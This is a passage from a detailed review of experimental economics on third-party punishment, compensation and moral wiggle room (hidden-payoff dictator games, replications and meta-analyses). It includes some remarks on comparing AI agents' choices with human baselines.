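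Eric Pedersen, William McAuliffe and Michael McCullough returned to the question in 2018 with five experiments that didn't use a money game. They borrowed a method from research on aggression, in which a stranger insults someone and the participant then gets a chance to retaliate. People whom the stranger had insulted became angry and punished. People who saw a friend insulted did the same to a lesser degree. People who saw a stranger insulted became slightly angry but generally did not punish. This result held when the researchers pooled the five experiments, so chance is a poor explanation for it. An insult isn't an unfair division of money, so these experiments are better evidence about bystanders in general than about the third-party punishment game.

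In the Zurich, Miami and insult experiments, victims punished more than onlookers did. This difference held when the options, the payment and the kind of harm changed, so it is a much more reliable finding about people than any particular rate of punishment by onlookers.

### Compensating the victim

The standard game does not let third parties give money to the victim, which is another way to put things right. In *Third-Party Sanctioning and Compensation Behavior*, Chavez and Bicchieri (2013) let third parties add to or deduct from the earnings of people who had played an ultimatum game. The third parties rewarded equal outcomes. When an outcome was unfair, they compensated the victim rather than punishing the other player, but they were willing to punish when they couldn't compensate.

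Later experiments had similar results. In studies described in *An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment* (2018), people who watched an allocator give a recipient only a small share of some money more often spent their own money to compensate the recipient than to punish the allocator. Dhaliwal and co-authors (2021) also note that third parties often prefer compensation when an experimenter makes them choose between the two.

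This evidence means that the punishment rate in the standard game overstates how many people want to punish, since some would rather help the recipient but can only punish. But these people are not simply obeying the experimenter. Concern for the recipient would explain why they prefer compensation, while punishing only because the game seems to call for it would not.

The new design could still produce a demand effect, because offering compensation and punishment suggests that an onlooker should intervene. A forced choice is worse because it rules out doing nothing. Testers who want to know whether an AI agent cares about a mistreated stranger should let it punish, compensate, reward or keep its money, and then compare it with people who had the same four options, not with the 60% figure.

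### Punishers who hope not to punish

Dictators who decline to look at hidden payoffs seem to want an excuse for taking the larger sum. In *Turning a blind eye, but not the other cheek*, Kriss, Weber and Xiao tested whether punishers look for excuses too. Participants first said whether they wanted to punish. A die roll then determined whether the punishment would go ahead, and participants reported the roll themselves. A participant who preferred to keep the money could choose to punish, report a roll that cancelled the punishment, and pay nothing.

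Nobody can prove that any one report is a lie, but if people are honest, the group's reports should match the odds. Bystanders who had chosen to punish reported far fewer of the rolls that would carry out the punishment than chance predicts. Victims did not show this reluctance. Kriss and colleagues conclude that bystanders punish reluctantly, saying they prefer to punish but avoiding it when they can do so undetected.

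This is the most damaging evidence about motive because it comes from people who had just said they wanted to punish. Onlookers in the standard game must spend some of their money out of concern for their image. Pedersen and colleagues cite similar evidence from an earlier experiment with a different game, in which observers of unfair treatment punished significantly less when they knew nobody would see their decision.

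However, people who punish less under uncertainty aren't always looking for an excuse. In six studies reported in *Proof Under Reasonable Doubt*, Toribio-Flórez, Saße and Baumert (2022) found that onlookers paid less to punish when it was unclear whether anyone had broken a norm. The people most sensitive to injustice towards others generally cut their punishment the most. If onlookers had wanted to save money, the people who cared least about justice should have cut theirs the most. Toribio-Flórez and colleagues suggest that some people worry about punishing someone unfairly. That worry can't explain the result of the experiment by Kriss and colleagues, because the die didn't affect whether anyone was guilty.

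### Anger, envy and self-protection

The Miami witnesses reported envy of the unfair dictator and hardly any anger. Their anger averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.41 for people who had watched a fair dictator and 1.28 for victims. Witnesses who started with $9, the same amount the unfair dictator ended up with, felt less envy, but their punishment was not significant either.

Jordan and her co-authors found the reverse. Onlookers who reported more anger spent more on punishment, by 0.8 to 0.9 cents for each additional point of anger on a seven-point scale. More envious onlookers did not spend more. The researchers conclude that punishment may reflect genuine anger at how the dictator treated the recipient.

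Part of the disagreement may come from when participants rated their feelings. The Miami students did so before they had a chance to punish, while the online participants did so afterwards. Someone who has just paid to reduce a stranger's earnings has a reason to remember being angry. Jordan and her co-authors recognise that punishing might make people angry, or that people might report anger because it seems a respectable motive. A better test would make a randomly chosen group of onlookers angrier and then see whether they spend more on punishment than the others.

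Genuine anger at seeing someone mistreated could still be self-protective. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) accept that third parties will often spend real money to punish anonymously, but they dispute the usual explanation that people do this to uphold cooperation in society. They propose that people take the mistreatment of others as a sign of how they will be treated themselves. In their experiments, people who had no information about how a player would treat them inferred it from how that player had treated others, and these inferences predicted punishment. When people did have that information, it predicted their punishment better than the player's treatment of others did.

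The Miami results fit this explanation somewhat poorly. Those students did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could have expected to meet the unfair dictator again, yet few witnesses punished. The explanation does fit the insult experiments, where people punished more on behalf of friends than of strangers, since an attack on a friend is a better warning that you may be mistreated too.

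Researchers still dispute why bystanders punish unfairness. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) states its position in its title, but it describes a long debate over whether people punish from strategic self-interest or moral commitment. An AI agent that punishes a selfish dictator has behaved like many human onlookers, but nobody can yet infer people's motives from that behaviour.

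### Litter in the station

Bystanders in field experiments don't know they are being studied, which avoids the most obvious problem with laboratory experiments. The economists Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors break norms in front of strangers in the main subway station in Athens, by littering or standing on the walking side of the escalator. A minority of the strangers objected, though no experimenter had prompted them and they were unlikely to meet the offender again.

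In later experiments in Germany with Bettina Rockenbach, the two economists compared direct punishment (such as telling the offender off) with indirect punishment (refusing to help the offender soon afterwards). Bystanders used both, but they were less likely to confront an offender when they could punish indirectly.

People punished others on a station platform without being asked, which contradicts the strongest version of the sceptics' view, that onlookers punish only because experiments ask them to. But these bystanders differ slightly from the onlookers in the laboratory game because they are minor victims, and everyone agrees that victims punish. Litter makes the station worse for everybody who uses it, and a person standing in the way delays the people behind.

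The low rate is also hard to interpret because a rebuke in a station may start a fight, whereas punishing in the laboratory costs a known sum and the dictator cannot retaliate. Someone who disapproves strongly could easily stay quiet to avoid a fight, so the field rate may understate the wish to punish, just as the laboratory rate overstates it.

In laboratory experiments, onlookers punish more as the dictator gives less. In a 2016 field experiment by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, however, more serious littering did not attract more punishment, either through confrontation or through refusing to help the litterer. Bystanders did worry more about retaliation when the violation was worse. That worry could explain why they didn't confront worse offenders more often, but it doesn't easily explain why they didn't refuse to help them more often, since refusing carries little risk.

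The laboratory evidence for the gradient comes largely from the strategy method. Fehr and Fischbacher used it, as did Jordan and her co-authors in their second experiment, where onlookers spent about 0.6 cents less for each extra 10 cents the dictator gave. Part of that slope might arise because a series of ever more unfair gifts hints to onlookers that they should punish more. In Jordan and her co-authors' first experiment, people who saw only one decision punished a selfish dictator more than a fair one, but the experiment couldn't measure a gradient because it had only two possible gifts.

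### A meta-analysis of a different question

*The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025) pooled studies of how people behave when a third party can step in. Across 82 effect estimates, third-party punishment had an effect of 0.80 standard deviations (95% interval 0.61 to 0.99). In the dictator game, for example, this would mean that dictators give more when a third party can punish them.

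Shen and colleagues measured how people responded to punishment, rather than how often third parties chose to punish, so their results don't prove that people reliably punish. Of the effect estimates they classified by who intervened, 36 came from experiments in which a computer program did so, and in about half of all the estimates intervening was free. A computer that fines every selfish player can make people more generous, but that doesn't show whether a human onlooker would pay to punish selfishness.

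The effect also varies widely between studies. Shen and colleagues report variances that imply a standard deviation of about 0.58 between true effects, so a rough prediction interval runs from −0.4 to 2.0. About one new study in eleven would have a true effect of zero or less. The Zurich dictators knew that an onlooker could punish them, but they gave 24.5 points on average, no more than dictators in the standard game give.

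People may also respond to punishment they only expect. In the online experiments, dictators and recipients both overestimated how much onlookers would punish, and dictators who expected more punishment for selfishness were less likely to be selfish. The researchers did not vary these expectations, so selfishness may instead shape the expectation, because selfish people find it convenient to expect no punishment. Still, a norm could survive with few punishers if enough people believe others will enforce it.

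### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would vary only the onlookers' options. Every onlooker would see one real decision, have as much money as the dictator started with, and be anonymous to the other players and the experimenters. One group could only punish the dictator, a second could punish or reward the dictator, a third could punish the dictator or compensate the recipient, and a fourth could do all three. Some people punish fair dictators by mistake or out of spite, so each group would include onlookers who saw a fair split, so that researchers could subtract their rate of punishment from the rate among those who saw an unfair one.

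If 40% of onlookers punish a selfish dictator when they can do nothing else, a study needs about 470 onlookers facing a selfish dictator in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. If punishment fell to the level that fair dictators receive when onlookers could reward the dictator instead, the sceptics would be right that the standard game creates the punishment. If it fell only when onlookers could compensate the recipient, punishment in the standard game would reflect real concern for victims rather than a wish to punish. If about the same share punished in every group, the evidence for Fehr and Fischbacher's reading would be much stronger.

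Adding the privately reported die roll to the same experiment would test why onlookers punish. Onlookers who want the dictator to lose money should report honestly whatever other options they have. If they punish mainly to look good, rolls that carry out the punishment should be underreported in every group, including those where onlookers chose punishment over compensation.

Whether punishment rises as the gift shrinks needs its own test, in which each onlooker sees only one gift, of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points. An AI agent could take the same test, with each gift shown in a separate conversation. If people turned out to punish all gifts below an even split equally, an agent that punished in proportion to the shortfall would match the published strategy-method results but not what people do when they meet one selfish dictator.

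## How large the moral wiggle room effects are in later studies

When people can choose without learning how their choice affects someone else, about four in ten don't find out. That average has hardly changed since Dana, Weber and Kuang published their experiment in 2007. The effect on generosity is less certain. Generous choices fell by 36 percentage points in the original experiment, but by 15.6 points on average in a later meta-analysis that pooled a wider mix of tasks. In close copies of the original game, they still fall by 25 points or more. Researchers have tested the experiment's other two excuses for choosing selfishly much less, and the results conflict.

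### The original four treatments

Dana, Weber and Kuang based four treatments, including the hidden-payoff game, on a choice between $6 for the dictator with $1 for the recipient and $5 for each. In the baseline, 19 dictators saw all the payoffs. Another 32 played the hidden-payoff game, and 16 of them had interests that conflicted with the recipient's, as in the baseline.

The plausible deniability treatment gave dictators a different excuse. If a dictator was too slow, a computer picked one of the two options at random, and the recipient couldn't tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen. Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2010), in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, explain that dictators had ample time to choose, so those who ran out of time had probably let it happen.

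In the multiple-dictator treatment, two dictators shared one recipient. The recipient got $1 only if both chose the selfish option, so either dictator could ensure that everyone got $5.

| Treatment | Dictators | Chose the selfish option |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19 | 5 (26%) |
| Hidden payoffs, interests in conflict | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| Plausible deniability | 29 | 12 of the 22 who decided in time (55%) |
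| Two dictators | 20 | 13 (65%) |

Generous choices fell from 14 of 19 to 6 of 16 when the payoffs were hidden. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for that 36-point drop runs from about 3 to 60 points, so the true effect could be trivial or large enough to turn most generous people selfish. The study also compared all three excuses with the same 19 baseline dictators. If those 19 were unusually generous, the estimates of all three effects are too high.

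Chance probably also enlarged the drop in the hidden-payoff treatment. Dictators decide whether to look before they know which version of the game they are in, so the share who don't look should differ between the versions only by chance. Larson and Capra's breakdown of the original data is consistent with eight of 16 dictators not looking in the conflict version and six of 16 in the version where interests agreed.

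Using all 32 dictators evens this out. Twelve took the $6 without looking, two took the $5 without looking, and 18 looked. Of the eight who looked and found a conflict, two took the $6. The expected share of selfish choices when interests conflict is then

12/32 + (18/32 × 2/8) = 52%

On this estimate, generosity fell by 25 points instead of 36, with a rough interval from −4 to 54. The experiment alone can't rule out that hiding the payoffs made no difference, so the evidence for the effect has to come mostly from later studies.

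The plausible deniability result depends on how the seven dictators whom the computer cut off are counted. Among those who decided for themselves, the selfish share was 28 percentage points higher than in the baseline, with an interval that just includes zero. The difference rises to 39 points if all seven are counted as selfish, on the assumption that they wanted the computer to make the selfish choice for them. This assumption favors the theory, since some of them may just have been slow.

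The multiple-dictator result is weaker evidence of excuse-making than it seems. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the selfish split is worth 6 − 5β to a lone dictator and the even split is worth 5, so the dictator shares if β is above 0.2. With three players, each gap counts half as much, so the selfish split is worth 6 − 2.5β and a dictator shares only if β is above 0.4. A dictator with β between 0.2 and 0.4 would therefore switch to the selfish split without needing an excuse.

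Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0.25, which predicts a rise of 30 percentage points in selfish choices. The observed rise was 39 points. The model does not explain the hidden-payoff result, because anyone with a β above 0.2 should look at the payoffs when looking is free.

### How often people don't look

Grossman and Hua's pooled avoidance rate of 45% is close to the 44% rate in their median study, so it isn't driven by a few extreme studies. In 11 of their 14 studies, more than a third of choosers didn't look. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) report an average of 40% in *Ignorance by Choice*, the first meta-analysis of this behaviour. Their figure is a little lower partly because they pooled several kinds of task, while Grossman and Hua included only the hidden-payoff game. Grossman and Hua also dropped one study that the meta-analysis had listed under that game,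 because the study didn't appear to use it.

People in many places and laboratories decline to find out how their choice affects the other person, so the behaviour has replicated well. How often they do this is much harder to predict. The range of 16% to 73% suggests a standard deviation of roughly 17 points between studies, so a new study's rate could fall almost anywhere between 10% and 80%. An AI agent that skipped the information 25% or 65% of the time would be within the range of human samples.

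Some of that spread comes from details such as whether the screen hides the payoffs by default. The average is also weak evidence that people avoid the information to excuse selfish choices, since a selfish chooser has no reason to look either. The drop in generosity is better evidence, because it comes from comparing people who can avoid the information with people who can't.

### How much generosity falls

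Vu and colleagues analysed 56 separate comparisons, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it. The original difference was 36 points, so this looks like the usual pattern of an effect shrinking by half or more when a study is repeated.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, though, and part of the gap comes from differences in what the studies asked people to do. The original figure comes from one decision per person in a single game and counts only the dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's. The pooled figure covers variations on the design, with about five decisions per participant. Researchers often vary the design to find out what weakens the excuse, for example by charging people to stay ignorant, and such treatments would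 lower the average.

The fairest test of whether the effect shrank compares the original with studies that used nearly the same game. The largest of these is *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022). They repeated three well-known experiments on excuses as a graduate course project at the University of Pittsburgh, and ran the hidden-payoff game with 213 undergraduates. Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, summarizes an earlier experiment by Zachary Grossman.

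| Experiment | Generous, payoffs visible | Generous, payoffs hidden | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 38% | 36 points |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 56 points |
| Grossman, 2014 | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 83% | 45% | 38 points |

If about half of the Pittsburgh students faced the conflict version, as a coin flip would imply, the interval for their 38-point drop is roughly 27 to 48 points, which excludes the pooled average of 15.6. Even with an effect this large, an exact copy of the original experiment could easily have missed significance. When Ahumada and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of the original size from their own data, the average p-value was 0.08.

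The Pittsburgh study isn't a direct replication, because each student made the decision both with the payoffs visible and with them hidden, and the money went to a local children's hospital instead of another participant. Someone who has just been generous with the payoffs visible may then feel freer to be selfish, or may want to be consistent, so the comparison could overstate or understate the effect of hiding them. Students may also be less willing to take $4 from a hospital to gain $1 than to take it from a fellow student, which would explain why only 17% did so when the payoffs were visible.

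Apart from any replication problem, the drop in generosity can also differ from the avoidance rate because some of the people who don't look would have been selfish anyway. Suppose 45% of choosers take the larger sum without looking, and 30% would be selfish even if they could see the payoffs. If all the selfish people are among those who don't look, only 15% of choosers are generous people who use not knowing as an excuse, and generosity falls by 15 points. If selfish people look as often as everyone else, 70% of those who don't look are generous people, and generosity falls by about 32 points.

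In the original experiment, a quarter of the dictators who looked and found a conflict chose selfishly, almost exactly the same share as in the baseline. That suggests selfish people looked about as often as the rest, but only eight dictators looked and found a conflict. In Larson and Capra's replication, 60% of those who did so chose selfishly, apparently three of five people. Larson and Capra suggest that even dictators who have looked have some cover for choosing selfishly, because the recipients don't know they looked.

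A human drop of 25 to 40 points is the better comparison for an AI agent that plays the original game once, with interests in conflict. The 15.6-point average is more suitable when the tester has changed the task substantially and has no close human study to use.

### The same effect in 20 countries

Most of this evidence comes from Western samples. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 7,978 participants, about 400 in each country. The countries included Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria as well as the United States and Germany. The journal reviewed the design before data collection, which prevented the researchers from choosing the analysis after seeing the results.

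Participants chose between a selfish and a generous division of money with a stranger under three conditions. In one, they decided privately with all payoffs visible. In another, they could avoid learning the stranger's payoffs. In the third, they saw all payoffs and knew their choice would appear online for all participants to see.

People made fewer generous choices when they could avoid learning how those choices affected others, even though finding out was free. Molho's briefing on the study, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, describes this effect as robust, though its strength varied between countries. Making the choices public had a negligible effect.

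A negligible effect is informative in a study this large. If each condition had its own third of the participants, about 2,660 people, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions would be less than 3 points, so an effect of publicity as large as the pooled 15.6 points would have been easy to detect. For a single country with 400 participants, the same calculation gives a margin of about 12 points, so one country's result should carry little weight.

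Dana, Weber and Kuang explained moral wiggle room partly by people's dislike of appearing unfair to others. The publicity result is evidence against that part of the explanation, at least when the others are anonymous strangers online. Molho points out that an audience who could remember the choice and act on it might matter much more.

The title's claim about guilt is harder to establish. Molho and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how prone people were to guilt compared with shame, and the people more prone to guilt responded more to the information. But the experiment varied what people knew rather than how guilty they felt. Someone who clicks past the button without thinking will also be less generous when the payoffs are hidden, even with no guilt to avoid. The experiment shows that the drop in generosity recurs across very different societies, which had not been shown before,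 but the reason for the drop is still uncertain.

### Studies that found no drop

Grossman and Hua also list null results, including the Norwegian experiments of Lind, Nyborg and Pauls, and have no settled explanation for them. Their list includes donations to charity, but the Pittsburgh students readily used the excuse when the money went to a hospital, so a charitable recipient does not by itself remove the effect.

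We should expect some null results. Even if hiding the payoffs lowered generosity by the pooled average in every study, from 60% to 44.4%, a study with 100 people in each condition would miss the effect about four times in ten. A null result is interesting when the study was large enough to detect the effect, or when something about the situation explains why the effect is absent.

Van der Weele and colleagues suspected that excuses matter in dictator games because dictators know nothing about the recipient, and that people would resist using excuses when the other player had already treated them well or badly. They tested this with 256 participants in Frankfurt, using the plausible deniability treatment in two games where one player responds to another.

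In the trust game, the first player could send money to the second, and the experimenters tripled it. The second player then kept everything or returned enough to make their earnings equal. In the other game, the first player could take money, and the second could pay to punish them. For half the participants, a computer might cut off a second player who was slow to decide.

The threat of being cut off made no significant difference in either game. The computer made only two of 256 decisions, compared with seven of 29 in the original dictator game. Van der Weele and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a more stable disposition than generosity towards strangers.

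Regner doubts that conclusion because 62.5% of the second players in their trust game were selfish even without an excuse. In the comparable studies he reviewed, that share was never above 35%, and 22% to 41% of people stayed generous even with an excuse. If a similar share of the Frankfurt players would have stayed generous regardless, there was hardly anyone whose behavior the excuse could have changed.

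A more selfish baseline is unsurprising given the payoffs. A dictator in the original game could give the recipient $4 at a cost of $1, while the second player in Frankfurt had to give up €3 or €6 to return the same amount. The null result is also imprecise. Selfish choices fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, with 64 people in each condition, and the interval for the change runs from a fall of about 18 percentage points to a rise of about 15. It excludes an effect as large as the original one but barely excludes the pooled average for hidden payoffs.

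Regner then ran the test with the original payoffs. The first player could take €2 for each player, or let the second player choose between €5 each and a split of €6 for themselves and €1 for the first player. In the first round, one of 16 second players chose selfishly in the baseline. In the timed version, the computer cut off four of 24 second players, and eight of the remaining 20 chose selfishly.

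Participants then swapped roles and played again, and the difference shrank. Three of 16 (19%) were selfish in the baseline, compared with five of the 18 (28%) who decided within the time limit. Regner trusts the first round more, since playing one role may affect how people play the other. That is reasonable, but the two rounds combined give 12.5% against 34%, a rise of about 22 points with an interval from 3 to 41. This is smaller than the rise in the first round alone, but the interval excludes zero.

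The evidence on plausible deniability consists of one small dictator experiment, one null result with a selfish baseline and one small positive result that faded when people played again. Van der Weele and colleagues and Regner both tested the treatment in reciprocity games, so the evidence for the dictator version still seems to come largely from the original 29 people. That is too few to treat its 55% as an established human rate.

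### Sharing the decision with another dictator

Regner repeated the multiple-dictator treatment and its baseline in a dictator game. In the first round, five of 15 dictators were selfish when they decided alone, and 12 of 20 were selfish when they shared the decision. In the second round, the counts were six of 15 and 12 of 20. As in the original study, selfish choices were more common when dictators shared the decision, but the increase over both rounds combined was about 23 percentage points instead of 39.

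Regner reports a p-value of 0.04 for the two rounds together. A two-sided test on these counts gives about 0.09, and some of the dictators who shared the decision are counted twice because they played the role in both rounds. The effect is in the original direction, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The Fehr and Schmidt model also predicts some rise here, because Regner kept the original payoffs.

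A different design provides better evidence that sharing a decision matters. In *The bystander effect in an N-person dictator game* (2013), dictators gave less when there were more of them. This held even when they could talk to each other or make their choice depend on what the others did, so uncertainty about whether somebody else would help can't be the whole reason.

### Risk as an excuse

Hiding the payoffs is one way to blur the link between a choice and its result. Risk is another, and Christine Exley (2015) found that people use it as a reason to keep money for themselves. She first asked participants how large a donation to a charity they valued as much as $10 for themselves. Suppose one person said $20. A 95% chance of a $20 donation should be worth only a little less than $10 to that person. If they would rather have $8 for themselves than give the charity that chance, they are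 treating a 5% risk that it gets nothing as a reason to keep the money.

People often dislike risk anyway, so Exley also measured how they valued the same gamble when their own money wasn't involved. They valued a charity's gamble 9.8 percentage points less when they compared it with money for themselves. They valued gambles that paid them 5.3 points more when they compared those gambles with money for the charity, as though risk became attractive when it helped them keep the money.

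Ahumada and colleagues repeated this with 68 students, of whom 56 gave usable answers. The charity's gamble lost 4.7 points of its value, compared with 9.8 in the original, and the drop was still statistically significant. The participants' own gambles gained 2.1 points, compared with 5.3 in the original, which could easily have been chance. The replication cut the number of separate decisions from 600 to 17 and replaced the Red Cross with the children's hospital. A cause closer to home may have made excuses less tempting.

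### Convenient beliefs about the other player

Rafael Di Tella and co-authors (2015) asked whether people persuade themselves that someone deserves to be treated badly. Two players each earn ten tokens. The allocator can move tokens between the two accounts. The other player can accept a private payment that makes everyone's tokens worth less, which the experimenters treated as corruption.

Some allocators could take up to eight tokens and others only two. Their partners didn't know which, so the partners' honesty couldn't depend on it. But allocators who could take eight were 32.5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that their partner was corrupt. Their estimate of the share of corrupt partners in the whole session was also 15.1 percentage points higher.

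In Pittsburgh the gap in beliefs about the partner was 22.5 points (p = 0.056), while the gap in beliefs about the whole session was 3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Ahumada and colleagues offer two reasons for not finding a session-wide gap. An allocator only needs to think badly of one person to justify taking that person's tokens, so beliefs about everyone else may not need to change. Their instructions also stated explicitly that partners didn't know the allocator's limit, which makes the convenient belief harder to hold. Ging-Jehli and co-authors kept the original instructions and found both gaps.

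The students' p-value of 0.056 is consistent with a real moral wiggle room effect that is smaller than first reported, so it is not a failure to replicate. Ahumada and colleagues chose samples with a 90% chance of detecting effects of the original size. If the true effect is half as large, which Holzmeister and colleagues found to be typical, that chance falls to about 37%.

Another replication, in Cologne, changed more of the design, including the wording and how allocators learned the number of tokens they could take, and the result reversed. Among allocators who could take only two tokens, 86% believed that their partner had taken the private payment, compared with 57% of those who could take eight. About 80% of partners had actually taken it. Because a moderate change in the procedure reversed the result, using beliefs as an excuse is the least dependable of the effects here.

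Ahumada and colleagues also checked whether the same people used different excuses. They sorted participants into those who were selfish with or without an excuse, those who were selfish only with an excuse, and those who were always generous. People who were selfish with or without an excuse in one game tended to be selfish in another, but using one excuse did not predict using another. They found no link between using different excuses in Exley's original data either.

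They acknowledge that people may limit how many excuses they make in front of the same experimenter in an hour, which would hide a real link between the different kinds of excuse. The samples were also small, with 66 people in the Pittsburgh comparison between risk and information. Still, these data don't support a single score for how readily a person looks for excuses. An AI agent that takes the larger sum without looking at hidden payoffs may behave quite differently when the excuse is a small risk or a low opinion of the other player, as people do.

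## Why people avoid learning what their choice does to others

Dana, Weber and Kuang argued that people in the hidden-payoff game avoid learning what their choice does to the recipient so that they can take the larger sum without looking or feeling selfish. Later experiments suggest that this motive accounts for only a minority of the avoidance, perhaps a fifth. Much of the rest looks like inattention or reluctance to make extra effort.

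### The usual inference and where it breaks

In the original experiment, 44% of choosers didn't look at how their choice would affect the other person, while only 26% chose selfishly when the payoffs were visible. Many later researchers have attributed this 18-point gap to people's concern for their image, since selfishness alone can't explain it.

That inference fails if unselfish people also skip the information for other reasons, such as inattention. Suppose that 30 of 100 choosers are selfish and 70 are generous, and that 40% of each group skims the screen and presses the button for the larger sum. The other 18 selfish people don't look either, because the information wouldn't change their choice. In total, 58 people don't look, which is 28 more than would choose selfishly if they knew the consequences, even though nobody is using ignorance as an excuse. Generous choices also fall from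 70 to 42, because 28 generous people weren't paying attention.

The usual method can also underestimate image concern, because it leaves out people who would choose selfishly either way but avoid the information to feel less selfish.

In their meta-analysis, Vu and colleagues considered inattention but concluded that selfishness is the main motive, because people who don't look are more likely to take the selfish option. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, call this conclusion premature. Without the information, the generous-looking option costs the chooser money and doesn't benefit the recipient on average, so anyone who hasn't looked, for whatever reason, has an incentive to take the larger sum.

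### Paying someone else

Exley and Kessler tested the motive directly by changing who gets the chooser's money. Their 2021 draft covered four studies, and the 2023 published version covers six, with 6,421 participants. Most were online workers playing for a tenth of the original sums, so option A paid 60 cents instead of $6. Everyone had to answer questions about the rules correctly before choosing.

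In the ordinary version, the chooser gets the 60 or 50 cents and another participant gets the hidden payoff. In the control version, a third participant gets the 60 or 50 cents, and the chooser gets nothing from either option. The screens, the hidden information and the click needed to reveal it stay the same. Someone who wants to look fair can reveal the payoffs and pick the fair option without losing any money, so concern about their image gives them no reason to avoid looking.

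| Study | Participants | Didn't look, own money | Didn't look, others' money | Avoidance due to image | Same, by the usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online | 67% | 54% | 19% | 51% |
| 2 | Online | 72% | 55% | 24% | 56% |
| 3 | Online | 65% | 51% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 | Students in a laboratory, original sums | 62% | 41% | 34% | not measured |
| 5 | Online | 65% | 56% | 14% | 40% |
| 6 | Online, original sums | 73% | 52% | 29% | 55% |

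The fifth column is the fall in avoidance divided by its starting level, so for study 1 it is 13/67, or 19%. Exley and Kessler conclude that image explains less than half of what the usual method implies. That holds in four of the five studies that allow the comparison. The exception is study 6, where the figure is just over half.

Pooled across the six studies, about 68% of choosers avoided the information when their own money was at stake and 52% did when it was not, a difference of about 15 points with an interval of roughly 11 to 20. The six estimates vary no more than chance would produce, which is unusual for this game, although a single team ran all of them. These avoidance rates are far above the broader pooled average of 45%, even though that average includes Exley and Kessler's own participants.

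The fall in generosity also replicated. When interests conflicted, selfish choices rose by 23, 27, 20, 7 and 28 percentage points in the five studies that measured it, and only the 7-point rise was not statistically significant.

### Did the control change anything else?

People might pay less attention when none of the money is theirs. If so, the control would contain extra careless avoidance and the estimate for image would be too low. Exley and Kessler model this by supposing that an attentive person skips the information when

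m < k + μ

Here m is what the information is worth to that person, k is the effort of looking, and μ is how much not knowing benefits their image. In the control μ is zero, so the difference in avoidance between the versions measures the share of people who avoid the information only because of μ. Careless people don't affect this difference as long as there are equally many in both versions.

To check that condition, study 5 added a version in which the chooser received both payoffs, so there was no one to be selfish towards and people had more reason to pay attention than in the ordinary game. Still, 55% didn't look, compared with 56% in the control, so how much money the chooser had at stake seems to have made little difference to attention.

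Not looking was a mistake in this version. Participants who looked could always choose the better total, $1.00 or $1.10, and would average $1.05, while those who picked A without looking would average 90 cents. More than half gave up an expected 15 cents to save a click, in a study that paid 50 cents for taking part. They also seem to have chosen almost at random. When A paid $1.10 and B paid 60 cents, 30% of all participants chose B. If everyone who looked chose the better option, more than half of those who didn't look chose the worse one.

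Such carelessness may be more common online. When their own money was at stake and A was better for both players, 13% to 22% of online choosers still took B, compared with 4% of the students in the laboratory. The laboratory study also gave the highest estimate for image, 34%, but because it had only 222 students, its interval is wide enough to include the online results.

The control has another weakness, which would make the estimate for image too high. Someone who will take the 60 cents regardless has no use for the information, but the same person may choose fairly between two strangers, and then the information is useful. Exley and Kessler's model allows the information to be worth more to people when their own money is at stake, but not less. Their data suggest that this matters. When payoffs were visible and interests conflicted, about a third of choosers in the first three studies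 took option A for themselves, but only 12% to 19% did so on behalf of someone else. So 14 to 20 more people in every hundred had a use for the information in the control, which is about as large as the 13 to 17 point fall in avoidance in the same studies.

Selfishness alone could explain much of the difference that Exley and Kessler attribute to image concerns. To rule this out, researchers need to know how the same person behaves when the payoffs are visible.

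### What remains without image concern

Part of the remaining avoidance comes from a dislike of hard choices or bad news. In studies 2 and 3, Exley and Kessler also ran versions in which option A paid 50 cents instead of 60. This meant the players' interests never conflicted, and the chooser could get equally good results whichever version of the game applied. With this change, avoidance in the control fell from 54% to 44%.

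Even when looking could reveal nothing unpleasant, 44% of participants didn't look. They weren't indifferent to other people, because when the payoffs were visible, 92% chose the option that was better for the other player.

### Defaults, screens and the order of information

Screen design affects avoidance more than the chooser's own money does. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed. That share was 25% when they had to click either way and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant.

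This result has two possible explanations. Doing nothing may be a good excuse because it doesn't feel like a decision, and having to click to stay ignorant removes that excuse. Or many people may take whatever path needs the least effort. Exley and Kessler found that requiring a choice cut avoidance from 45% to 20% even with others' money at stake and no conflict, where people had no need for an excuse. With the chooser's own money at stake and a possible conflict, requiring a choice cut avoidance from 65% to 21%. The larger fall in the second case fits the excuse explanation, but the two comparisons come from different studies with different payoffs.

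Grossman and Hua say that people readily overcome a default of ignorance when it no longer serves as an excuse. But 44% of participants in the conflict-free control didn't look, which suggests that this isn't true of online workers, at least.

Splitting the decision across two screens, one for deciding whether to learn the effect on others and one for making the choice itself, may matter as much as whether ignorance is the default. In *Unwillingly Informed* (2025), Grossman, Hua and colleagues kept ignorance as the default and still found far less of it with separate screens. The reduction was more than half, according to the later version of their abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments. However, Grossman's 2014 experiment had almost the same avoidance rate in an unpublished one-screen version as in the published two-screen one. Exley and Kessler required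 people to choose whether to learn the effect and put that choice on its own screen, so their experiment combined both changes.

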